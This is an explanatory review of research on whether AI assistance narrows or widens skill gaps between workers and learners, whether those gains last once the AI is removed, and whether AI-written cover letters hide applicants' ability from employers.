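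Merali suggests that people may aim for a fixed standard and stop once they reach it. But a grade of 5 or more doubled the payment for a task, and the average grade was below 5, which makes this explanation less convincing. Perhaps people couldn't tell that the model's answer was better than their own version, which would be the opposite mistake from trusting a weaker tool.

The 2026 version of Benzell and Myers's paper compares workers with the technology's "effective skill" instead of its capability. If that means what a worker gets out of the technology, Merali's results suggest that it can stay the same while the models improve. Testing a new model on its own would then not be enough to predict whether it will narrow or widen a gap. In Merali's tasks, most of the gap could have disappeared if everyone had submitted the strongest models' answers unchanged. But people changed the answers,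 so their own skill could still affect the result.

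## What predicts who does well with AI?

People who are good at a task without AI tend to be good at it with AI too, but there are enough exceptions that using AI looks partly like a separate skill. The more exceptions there are, the less reliably a person's assisted work indicates their unassisted skill. Suppose five people score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 alone, and 75, 77, 79, 81 and 83, respectively, with an assistant. The gap between top and bottom falls from 40 points to 8, but if the scores are exact, a manager who sees only the assisted ones can still rank the five people correctly by unassisted skill. If the five people got the same assisted scores in a different order, the gap would be just as small, but that ranking would be wrong.

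Researchers usually measure this with the correlation between assisted and unassisted scores, which doesn't depend on the size of the gap. In the example, the correlation is 1 even though the gap shrank by 80%.

### Do the best people stay ahead?

The clearest evidence that people who do better without AI also do better with it comes from creative work. *Generative AI Does Not Erase Individual Differences in Human Creativity* reports two studies with a total of 442 participants. In the first, people wrote stories alone and with GPT-4o. Someone whose unassisted writing was one standard deviation (SD) more original than average wrote assisted stories that were about 0.42 SD better than average. In the second, the assisted tasks were entirely different from the unassisted ones, and both general creativity (0.39) and intelligence (0.35) still predicted who did well with AI.

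James Kaufman, one of the researchers, says in UConn Today's *Neag School Researcher Finds That Human Creativity Still Matters* (2026) that people who were more creative without AI also tended to do better with it. The article calls AI an "amplifier" of such differences, but these figures show only that people's ranking with AI partly matched their ranking without it, which could happen whether the gap grew or shrank.

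Even two unassisted scores don't match perfectly, so 0.42 isn't as low as it may sound. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, a one-point lead on the first task shrank to 0.41 points on the second without ChatGPT and to 0.14 points with access to it. Much more of the original order disappeared there than in the story-writing study. Perhaps people put more of their own ideas into a story than into a press release that ChatGPT could write by itself.

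An experiment at IG Group, a British online trading company, compared occupations instead of individuals. In *The GenAI Wall Effect* (2025), Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues asked three groups of employees to outline and then write an article for the company's website, and gave randomly chosen members of each group an AI tool. The 78 participants were 12 web analysts who wrote such articles regularly, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers (Rand, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, 2026). The table gives average grades out of 5 (Harvard Business Review, *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts*, 2026).

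| | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

AI removed the analysts' advantage in outlining. In writing, the marketers nearly matched the analysts, but the technologists did no better with AI (3.42, according to Rand) than without it. AI cut the average time to write an article from 87 minutes to 22.

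In *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’*, Candelon and Bojinov (2026), the second of whom also worked on the experiment, blame the technologists' editing. They describe the technologists as highly capable with AI tools but short of marketing knowledge. The technologists cut phrases that looked like spin, made articles too short for search engines and removed invitations to sign up or click. On this account, subject knowledge matters more than skill with AI tools. However, Harvard Business Review reports that many technologists simply pasted in the AI's suggestions. None of these accounts gives a grade for the AI's own draft, so it's unclear whether the technologists made good text worse or the marketers improved mediocre text. The near tie between analysts and marketers is also imprecise, because there were only 12 analysts and presumably only about half of them had AI.

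### Is using AI a separate skill?

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) tried to measure people's ability with AI separately from their ability alone. They analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered some questions alone and then others with either GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. After allowing for question difficulty, GPT-4o improved people's performance by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16.

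A model with two abilities per person, one for working alone and one for working with AI, predicted answers better than a model with a single ability. The two abilities correlated at 0.34. If both are normally distributed, then for two randomly chosen people, the one who is better alone is also better with AI about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

That figure is probably too low. Most participants answered only three questions alone, which gives little evidence of their unassisted ability. Among those who answered six, the correlation was 0.64. At that correlation, if one person is better than another alone, they would also be better with AI about 72% of the time. Even if the true correlation were at the top of that estimate's margin of error, unassisted ability would leave more than a third of the variance in ability with AI unexplained.

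Riedl and Weidmann also found that AI narrowed the spread of ability. The 59% reduction they report is in the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The standard deviation fell by about 35%, partly because of a ceiling effect.

Copying can't explain all of the gains, because people also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone. To find out what good users did differently, the researchers had language models rate people's messages for signs that the writer was keeping track of what the AI knew and adapting to it. People with higher ratings did better with AI, but the ratings had no clear link to how well people did without it. But the difference between the two links was only just distinguishable from zero. A clear, well-specified message might also get a high rating and a good answer even if its writer never thought about what the AI knew.

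In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) make a stronger claim for a separate skill. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to study how language models work for at least three hours a day over three days. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except language models. In the exam that followed, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the others 48%.

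"AI Interaction Competence", the ability to elicit, filter and verify what an AI produces, predicted who gained from ChatGPT, but neither grades nor prior knowledge clearly did. Students who knew little about the subject benefited more than others if they had this competence, and much less if they lacked it.

There are several reasons for caution. The exam tested what students had learned with AI, not the quality of work they could produce with it. Anand and Idan first say that students assessed their own competence before the experiment, but later say that they inferred it from behaviour and never asked students to assess it. Because the subject was language models, students who were good at using ChatGPT may simply have been more interested in it. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine out of the group with it, so the remaining students may no longer have been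 comparable. The study also found no clear effect of grades, but it was too small to rule one out.

If using AI is a skill, people should get better with practice. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) examined a week of conversations with Claude in February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The gap was about three points when users were compared on the same narrow type of task, and about four after also adjusting for the model, the country and the kind of use. Longer-term users also refined their work with Claude more often and handed over whole tasks less often.

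But these people chose to sign up early and to stay. Suppose half of all new users succeed 70% of the time and the other half 60%, for an average of 65%. If everyone in the less successful half quits within six months, the average rises to 70% even though nobody has improved. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, and following the same people over time would largely solve it. Claude itself judged whether each conversation succeeded, so the measure may also favour users who write in a way that Claude handles well.

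### Knowing when to rely on AI

One part of the skill is calibration, which is how closely a person's confidence, in themselves or in the AI, matches actual accuracy. Someone who is right 60% of the time would gain 15 percentage points by taking the answers of an AI that is right 75% of the time, but if they believe they are right 80% of the time, they will keep their own answers. Underconfidence can also lower accuracy, since someone who is right 85% of the time loses 10 points if they defer to the same AI.

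Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested this with 732 people. Each participant looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person shown was over 21. A random two-thirds also saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and the researchers told participants that it was better than the average person but worse than the best.

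The researchers measured participants' ability and calibration as they judged the photographs without AI. They defined calibration as the difference between a person's average confidence and their accuracy, so someone who is 80% confident on average but right 65% of the time is off by 15 points. About 80% of participants were overconfident.

AI raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%, and people with lower ability gained more. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 1.4 points. The largest gains, nearly 10 points, went to people who were bad at the task and aware of it. Calibration made no difference to accuracy among people who never had AI, so it matters for using advice but not for judging faces.

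The performance gap between someone a quarter of the way from the top and someone a quarter of the way from the bottom was 5.8 points without AI and 3.9 with it, a fall of 34%. Caplin and colleagues estimate that the gap would have fallen by 61%, to 2.3 points, if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. The weakest people were also among the worst calibrated, so they missed much of the help they needed most. The 61% estimate is less certain than the 34% because it extends a statistical pattern to a situation that nobody in the experiment was in.

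In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), who also worked on the original study, found the same pattern among 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, but the effects were small. AI raised average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about half a percentage point more than others of similar accuracy. Under two other measures of calibration, chance could easily explain the link.

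*Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an older experiment, found that people who overestimated their own performance relied less on an AI and did worse. But people who underestimated themselves were more accurate than those who judged themselves correctly. Modesty may help more than accurate self-knowledge if modest people make better use of a good adviser. The result could also be an artefact, because someone with a high score has more room to underestimate it.

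### Can people judge their own assisted work?

Using AI seems to make it harder for people to judge their own performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people with AI scored about three points higher than those without it, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Similarly, the experienced programmers in METR's study believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

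People also misjudge how much they use AI and what they gain from it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people used AI on simple tasks much more often than others predicted. It saved them no measurable time or effort, and people who worked without AI reported slightly less mental effort.

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game with or without AI help. Players with help ended with about 27 of the 64 discs on average, compared with 22 for the others, and rated their own performance higher, which was accurate for that round. But those who did best with AI tended to do worse in rounds without it (a correlation of −0.31). Perhaps players who copied the most moves scored highest with AI and learned least.

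This is the opposite of the result for creative writing. In a game where an AI can supply a strong move at every turn, people do well by following it, whereas a story leaves more room for their own ideas. Whether people rank the same with AI as without it probably depends on how much they must add to the AI's work.

How good people think they are with AI doesn't seem to predict much either. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how carefully they used a language model nor how well they did on a science task with it. Trusting AI may make people less careful. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey can't show which caused which.

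### Will the skill last?

There is some evidence that skill with AI is consistent, at least within a session. Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's ability with AI twice, once from questions the AI could solve alone and once from questions it couldn't. The two estimates correlated at 0.80. But each person used a single model, so the study can't show whether people who were good with GPT-4o in 2024 would be good with a model from late 2026.

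People may well rank differently with a different kind of AI. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people answered questions either alone or with a recommendation from an AI they couldn't talk to. On every question the AI got wrong, people who received its advice did worse than people who answered alone. Participants also varied greatly in how readily they followed the advice. Someone who always follows it will rank high with a good AI and low with a bad one, even if their skill stays the same.

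Parts of the skill seem teachable. The workshop in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* changed how students used a language model but hardly changed their opinion of their own skills. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 95 undergraduates studied construction engineering. On a later test without AI, students who had used AI with a structured guide to prompting scored 0.86 SD higher than those who had used lecture slides. Students who had used AI without the guide scored only 0.09 SD higher than the lecture slides group. Caplin and colleagues cite studies in which training improved people's calibration, sometimes in less than an hour, but nobody in their own experiment received such training.

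Guidance on a task may also partly make up for a lack of skill with AI. Anand and Idan gave some of the beginners who had ChatGPT a map of the topics to study and a suggested order. These beginners averaged 45% in the exam, against 38% for those without the map, and their scores were less spread out. Students with low competence in using AI seemed to benefit most, though the evidence for both effects is weak. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. Anand and Idan also recommend training sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, but didn't test these in their experiment.

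Theorists disagree about whether the skill will keep its value as AI improves. In Gans's model, knowing where an AI is unreliable is worth less when the AI is unreliable in fewer places. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that correcting workers' beliefs about an AI helps them most when its capability is intermediate. Mistaken beliefs do workers little harm when the AI is very weak, because it has little to offer, or very strong, because it seldom needs overruling. But in that paper's model, employers lose more from workers' overestimating an AI when the AI is more capable.

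Riedl and Weidmann expect the opposite, that better models will benefit skilled users more. In their data, skill with AI made a bigger difference on questions the AI was likely to get right. Even when the AI could give the right answer, some people failed to get it or didn't accept it. When people using GPT-4o went from a right answer to a wrong one, the AI's advice was usually correct.

Avoiding those mistakes doesn't take much skill. In the experiment with photographs, 68% of the people who had AI would have done better by copying its estimate every time. Merali's consultants and managers likewise made the strongest models' answers worse. If an AI is better than nearly everyone at a task, the most useful habit is to leave its answer alone. People could learn that quickly, and it requires little knowledge of the task.

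Skill in wording requests will probably stop mattering first, because developers can train models to infer what users mean or ask them. Knowing the subject should matter for longer wherever the user has information the AI lacks or can spot its errors. The marketers at IG Group, for example, knew their readers. A better model might have written an article that even the technologists could publish unchanged, and their grades would then have depended very little on what they knew about marketing.

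## Do the gains remain when the AI is taken away?

Most of the gain in performance disappears when people lose the AI, and much of the gap between stronger and weaker performers returns. People sometimes keep part of the gain, especially if they worked through the problem themselves while they had help. When the AI does the work for them, they often learn less than people who never had AI help.

### The education gap comes back

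The experiment in Argentina by Cruces and colleagues measured the education gap with AI and again, minutes later, without it. Participants answered a boss's email with or without an AI assistant, and then everyone took a follow-up test without the assistant. They had to explain the root cause of the problem, as if the boss had asked in person before reading their reply, and answer two multiple-choice questions about the material. Better answers earned more money in both parts.

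The table gives average scores in SD. On each test, less educated people who never had AI score zero.

| | Email, no AI | Email, with AI | Follow-up, never had AI | Follow-up, had AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.242 | 0 | 0.171 |
| More educated | 0.548 | 1.382 | 0.300 | 0.371 |
| Gap | 0.548 | 0.139 | 0.300 | 0.200 |

Less educated people who used AI wrote much better emails than more educated people who worked alone. On the follow-up, they fell behind that group again, scoring 0.171 against 0.300, though this difference could be due to chance. They also scored 0.200 SD lower than the more educated people who had used AI.

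Earlier access to AI raised the average follow-up score of less educated people by 0.171 SD and didn't lower that of more educated people. Cruces and colleagues reasonably conclude that people did more than delegate, but some or all of the gain may come from remembering the AI's diagnosis rather than getting better at diagnosing problems. AI raised the share of less educated people who identified the root cause in their email from about 50% to 84%, and the follow-up then asked for the same root cause. The gain came entirely from that question, since earlier access to AI made no difference to the multiple-choice answers.

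To find out whether people had learned to diagnose problems, the researchers would have had to give them a new one, ideally days or weeks later. They acknowledge this, and say that gains "carry over" rather than that people learned.

### Time spent on the problem

Cruces and colleagues also examined which AI users did well on the follow-up. They split the people with access at the median, once by how much of the task they had asked the AI to help with and once by how long they had spent on the task.

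| Help from the AI | Time on the task | Email score | Follow-up score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | More | 1.88 | 0.73 |
| More | Less | 1.97 | 0.07 |
| Less | More | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Less | Less | 0.55 | −0.15 |

People who got a lot of help wrote equally good emails whether they worked quickly or slowly. But those who worked quickly scored 0.07 on the follow-up, slightly below the average of about 0.16 among people who never had AI. The assistant could produce a correct diagnosis in seconds, and people could paste it into the email without checking it against the figures in the boss's report. About 64% of those who used the assistant included a full copy of its text in their answer. To explain the diagnosis afterwards, people needed to have at least read it properly, which takes time.

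Cruces and colleagues interpret this as evidence that gains carry over when people combine heavy AI use with sustained effort. Their figures also fit a simpler reading, in which time and AI help contributed separately and time contributed about three times as much. People who spent more time scored about 0.65 SD higher on the follow-up, whether they got much help from the AI or little. People who got more help scored only about 0.2 SD higher, whether they spent much time or little.

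This analysis is exploratory, and the study did not assign anyone to work slowly. Careful people may both work longer and remember more, and the recorded time includes any breaks. The pattern held after adjustment for education, age, gender and work experience. But it doesn't explain why the education gap came back, because quick, heavy use of the AI was about as common among less educated people (21%) as among more educated ones (24%).

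### When people learn less with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn from work they do with AI. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to write two short programs using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write both programs in full if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which suggests the group without AI averaged closer to 65%.

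The engineers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that chance could explain. The gap between their scores and those of the engineers without AI was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The engineers without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to recognise them. Programmers also need this skill to check code written by AI.

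Engineers with AI scored lower on average at every level of coding experience. The trial therefore provides no evidence that AI narrowed the gap in what people learned, but only four participants had less than four years of experience, far too few to test this.

School students had a similar problem in mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which some students practised with help from GPT-4. According to PsyPost, the trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. One group had a tutor that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, another had a guarded tutor that gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions, and a third had only textbooks and notes.

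The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that the plain tutor raised performance during practice by 48% and the guarded one by 127%. When the students then worked without AI, those who had used the plain tutor did 17% worse than those who had never had an AI tutor. The guarded tutor largely prevented this loss, which was its main benefit once it was taken away. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought that both groups were well ahead.

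Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found losses after only 10 to 15 minutes of use. They ran three online experiments with 1,222 people in total, two using fraction problems and one using reading questions. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, GPT-5 had already been given the solutions, so participants could get an answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. The table shows how people did on those three.

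| | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeat experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The loss in the top row is probably overstated. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems or failed an attention check. These exclusions removed 26% of the comparison group but only 3% of the AI group, where weaker participants could use the AI's answers to solve enough problems. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they screened people with a short test before anyone had AI, and the difference between the groups fell from 17 percentage points to 6.

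Liu and colleagues emphasise that people gave up more easily after using AI, in that they skipped more problems. But in the repeat experiment, which was the largest, chance could explain the difference in skipping. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the difference in scores in each experiment.

The comparison group probably got better through practice that the AI users missed, and some AI users probably lost interest when the AI was taken away. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, so they had little reason to persist. Both explanations are more likely than adults forgetting how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. The researchers tested people immediately, so they can't say whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

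*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, links this kind of loss more directly to skill gaps. The researchers tested 54 computer science students on their knowledge of web programming, then asked them to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

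Among students who used the chatbot, those who knew more beforehand built better games. Nearly all the students who used the agent built good games, and their prior knowledge did not predict the quality. But the agent users did much worse than the chatbot users on questions about their own code, and those who had known less beforehand still understood less of it.

When everyone later had to add features to their game with only the chatbot, the students who had used the agent did slightly better than the others, apparently because they started from code that worked. The study also can't show that the agent's users became worse programmers, because its comprehension questions covered only one program.

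### When the gains last

Customer support workers seem to have learned something from their AI tool. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a software company where an AI assistant raised support workers' output by about 15%. The assistant occasionally failed, and workers had to answer customers without its suggestions. During these outages, workers who had already used it remained more productive than they had been before they got it. The gains were larger among those who had used it for longer and followed its suggestions more closely.

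An outage is a good test in some ways, because workers don't choose when it happens, they face new customers, and it is more realistic than a quiz. But outages were rare, and people who follow advice closely may be more eager to learn in general.

The result seems to conflict with the experiments in which people who relied heavily on AI learned least, but the support workers had the tool for months. They also had to read each suggestion, decide whether it suited the customer and see how the customer reacted. Many problems came up repeatedly, so workers could remember a reply they had copied the week before. Using a good suggestion under these conditions is a form of practice, unlike copying the answer to a fraction problem.

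Students can also learn more with an ordinary chatbot. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes asked 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States to spend up to 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and writing an essay on it. About half could use AI, and roughly two-thirds of those did. All the students then took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed AI for the essay averaged 63%, against 56% for the others, a difference of 0.27 SD. A week later, they were still about five percentage points ahead on new questions, again a difference of 0.27 SD.

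Students who had been allowed AI also broke the rules more often on the first test. Excluding the rule-breakers reduces the effect on that test to between 0.15 and 0.27 SD, depending on whether Contractor and Reyes identify them from supervisors' notes, students' own reports or both. The lead a week later is therefore better evidence of learning.

These students mostly asked the AI to explain things. Compared with the others, they spent 12% less time writing, 10% more time reading and searching, and about the same time overall. The overall time may differ outside a laboratory, where students have other things to do. Contractor and Reyes point out that many students use AI to finish sooner, so they could learn more per minute but less in total.

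Contractor and Reyes also collected 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments on learning. The average gain, including their own results, is 0.18 SD, but the estimates range from clear losses to large gains. Many of the experiments tested specially designed tutors, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of using a chatbot freely. In the programming studies that Maier and colleagues pooled, learners who had used AI did no better than other learners in exams without it.

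Few experiments have tested people after a delay. Contractor and Reyes found two others, one on writing cover letters and one on modifying code, and both reported gains of 0.41 SD after a day or a week. But Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed a lasting loss. So the timing of the test doesn't explain why the results differ.

### Which learners gain?

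When everyone does the same task with AI, weaker performers usually improve most. There is less evidence on learning, and it tends to show larger gains for stronger students. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the quarter of students with the lowest college grades gained only 0.05 SD from access to AI, while the other three quarters gained 0.19 to 0.29 SD. Grouping students by university entrance score gave similar results. Each quarter contained only about 50 students, with and without AI, so these estimates are rough.

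A classroom trial found the same tendency. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 SD, more than a year of typical progress, and that stronger students gained most. A tutor can therefore raise average ability while widening the gap.

Access to a tutor doesn't guarantee any gain, since the Turkish students who had the plain tutor ended up behind. The results may differ because teachers in Sierra Leone directed how students used the tutor, while in Turkey, according to Bastani and colleagues, students tried to use the plain tutor as a "crutch" while they practised. However, the two trials also differed in country and AI model.

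Weaker learners might gain less partly because they ask for help sooner and more often. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, studied this with 132 adults who solved logic puzzles by working out the order of six objects from a few clues. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, and then alone again. The help came from a simulated AI that was always right. Each request lost them a small number of points and revealed the positions of one object or three, depending on the group.

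The 24 heaviest users, who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles, did worse on the final puzzles than people who had started out equally good and never asked. They placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly, against 4.99, and took 116 seconds, against 78. The 36 lighter users did about as well as similar people who never asked. But people chose how often to ask, and someone who is slow to learn a puzzle has more reason to want help, so heavy use may be partly a result of weak learning.

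Wu and colleagues did randomise access, so the skill gaps can be compared directly. They measured performance by the number of objects people placed correctly per minute, and split each group at the median of its initial performance. Among people who never had help, the initially stronger half finished at 4.82 and the weaker half at 3.36, a gap of 1.46. Among those who could reveal three objects at a time, the stronger half finished at 5.19 and the weaker half at 2.63, a gap of 2.56.

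The weaker half had asked for help on 37% of the puzzles, and the stronger half on 22%. People in the weaker half were also more likely to believe they had found a strategy, despite their lower scores. But each half had only about 21 people, and by a rough calculation, chance could explain the difference between the two gaps.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports a related pattern among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. Between 2018 and 2025, users whose records showed stronger signs of AI replacing practice tended to improve more slowly, except for those on the rosters of two elite programming competitions. The study is observational, so it can't show whether these elite competitors used AI better or would have kept improving anyway.

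### Can experts lose skills they already have?

The studies so far mostly concern people who are learning something. Experts have already learned their skills, and could lose them only by falling out of practice. The best-known evidence that this happens comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel that may become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

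A fall of about a fifth would matter a great deal to patients, but this study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, was observational. The researchers compared different patients at different times and did not randomly choose who would be examined without AI. The later patients may have had fewer growths to find, or the doctors may have been busier. A stronger test would have doctors examine the same recordings before and after months of routine AI use, and compare their results with those of doctors who had never used it.

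The average also doesn't show whether the best or the weakest doctors lost more skill. If the best lost more, the gap in unassisted ability would narrow, but only because skilled doctors had become worse.

### Learning or delegating?

In most of these studies, people who asked the AI for explanations or hints did better afterwards than people who asked it for finished work. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the engineers in their study and sorted nearly all of the AI users into six patterns of use. Twelve people relied on the AI to write or fix their code, and they averaged about 33% on the quiz. Another twelve asked it about concepts or had it explain its code, and they averaged about 69%, roughly the same as engineers who worked without AI. Two people in this second group let the AI write the code first and then questioned it until they understood. They scored 86%, compared with 39%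 for the four who only pasted what it wrote.

Students' essays at Middlebury show the same contrast. Contractor and Reyes classified about a third of the AI users as mostly having the AI do the work for them. Access to AI improved this group's first essays by 0.54 SD, but the gain was gone a week later, when they wrote without it. Students who mostly used AI to help them understand wrote first essays hardly better than those of students without AI. A week later they were 0.22 SD ahead, although that estimate is imprecise. The two groups of AI users differed much less on the knowledge test.

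*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that people choose how to use the AI, which weakens such comparisons. In Liu and colleagues' repeat experiment, for example, people who said they had used the AI mainly for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. But people who had access and said they never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that had no AI. The AI can't have taught fractions to people who didn't use it, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start, even though the short test beforehand showed no clear difference. The people who asked for hints may have had some of the same advantage.

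Bastani and colleagues' trial largely avoids this problem because the researchers decided who got answers and who got hints. It is the best evidence here that delegation itself reduces learning, at least for school mathematics. It also suggests that a tool's design can protect the learning of people who would otherwise let the AI do the work.

In a later study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) randomised the charge for hints. Some of the 124 participants lost 0.1 points per hint, others lost 0.18, and a third group had no access to hints. Participants with the lower charge asked for hints about twice as often as those with the higher charge. From the first unassisted round to the last, they improved by 1.32 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those with the higher charge and 1.95 for those without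 access. We would expect this order if easy help reduces learning, but the evidence that each group differs from the next is weak.

In the researchers' statistical model, the share of time people spent working alone before asking for a hint predicted how much they improved, but the number of hints they requested did not. Someone who struggles with a puzzle for a minute before asking may therefore learn nearly as much as someone who never asks, while someone who asks at once has skipped the practice. This too is only an association, but it fits the result from Argentina, where time spent on the problem predicted later scores better than the amount of help did.

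In this experiment, people's scores with AI were a misleading guide to what they could do alone. When the researchers predicted everyone's performance in the final round from the middle round, their predictions were too high for the people who had used AI and too low for those who hadn't.

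## Can employers still recognise able applicants?

Employers who judge applicants by their writing face the same problem as the researchers in the logic-puzzle experiment, because many applicants now write with AI. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an online freelance market, where a good cover letter became a much weaker sign of a good worker after ChatGPT's release. Employers there began to give more weight to applicants' past work, which doesn't help able people with none to show.

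### Why a letter can reveal ability

A good letter can reveal ability because able applicants find it easier to write. This idea comes from the theory of signalling, which the economist Michael Spence set out in 1973. Suppose a carefully tailored letter is worth $10 to an applicant in better job prospects. Writing one takes effort equivalent to $5 for an able applicant and $15 for a less able one. Only the able applicant writes one, so the employer can tell them apart. If AI cuts the effort to the equivalent of $1 for both, both send a tailored letter, and the employer can no longer tell who is able. Once employers realise this, they have little reason to reward such letters.

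Cover letters also used to show how much an applicant wanted the job. In a column for Knowledge at Wharton, the economist Judd Kessler points out that when an excellent letter took hours to write, only strong candidates who were very interested in a particular job would write one. With AI, a candidate can now send hundreds.

### When a smaller gap hides ability

A simple model shows when narrowing leads to masking. Suppose that

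letter quality = k × ability + noise

Here k is how strongly ability affects the letter, and noise is everything else, such as luck or a friend's help. Ability and noise are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, so ability accounts for k² ÷ (k² + 1) of the variation in letters. If AI cuts k from 1 to 0.25, that share falls from 50% to about 6%.

The table compares this case with two others, assuming normal distributions. The gap is the expected difference between the letters of two applicants whose abilities are 2 SD apart.

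| | k | Variance of noise | Gap between letters | Share reflecting ability | Abler of two random applicants writes the better letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 75% of the time |
| AI reduces k only | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 6% | 58% |
| AI reduces k and noise in proportion | 0.25 | 1/16 | 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| AI adds noise only | 1 | 3 | 2 | 25% | 67% |

If AI reduces k but not the noise, an employer who picks the better letter does little better than one who tosses a coin. If the noise shrinks in proportion to k, the gap narrows just as much, but the letters still reveal as much about ability to an employer who can notice finer differences. AI can also mask ability without narrowing the gap. For example, if only some applicants use it, and they are no more or less able than the rest, letters will vary more for reasons unrelated to ability.

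To detect masking, researchers therefore need to check whether the better letters still come from the better workers, not just how similar letters have become. The model in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* also allows for either result, depending on how AI changes experts' applications compared with those of non-experts. In the paper's experiments on hiring and start-up investing, applicants' access to ChatGPT made evaluators 4% to 9% less accurate, a modest loss.

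### Letters before and after ChatGPT

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short online tasks. Each applicant sends a short letter and a bid, the price they want for the job. The jobs date from January 2021 to July 2024, and slightly more than half came before ChatGPT.

To measure how well a letter suited the job, the researchers had a language model answer nine questions about it, each worth up to two points. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job post and understood the task, and these counted double. The other four covered general quality, including relevant experience and clear English. A letter almost identical to another by the same person got no points for tailoring. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as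 close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other. The researchers also timed how long each applicant took between opening the job post and applying.

Before ChatGPT, a cover letter one standard deviation better improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering their bid by $25.67 did. The average bid was about $150. In the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement in the letter was equivalent to lowering the bid by only $14.85.

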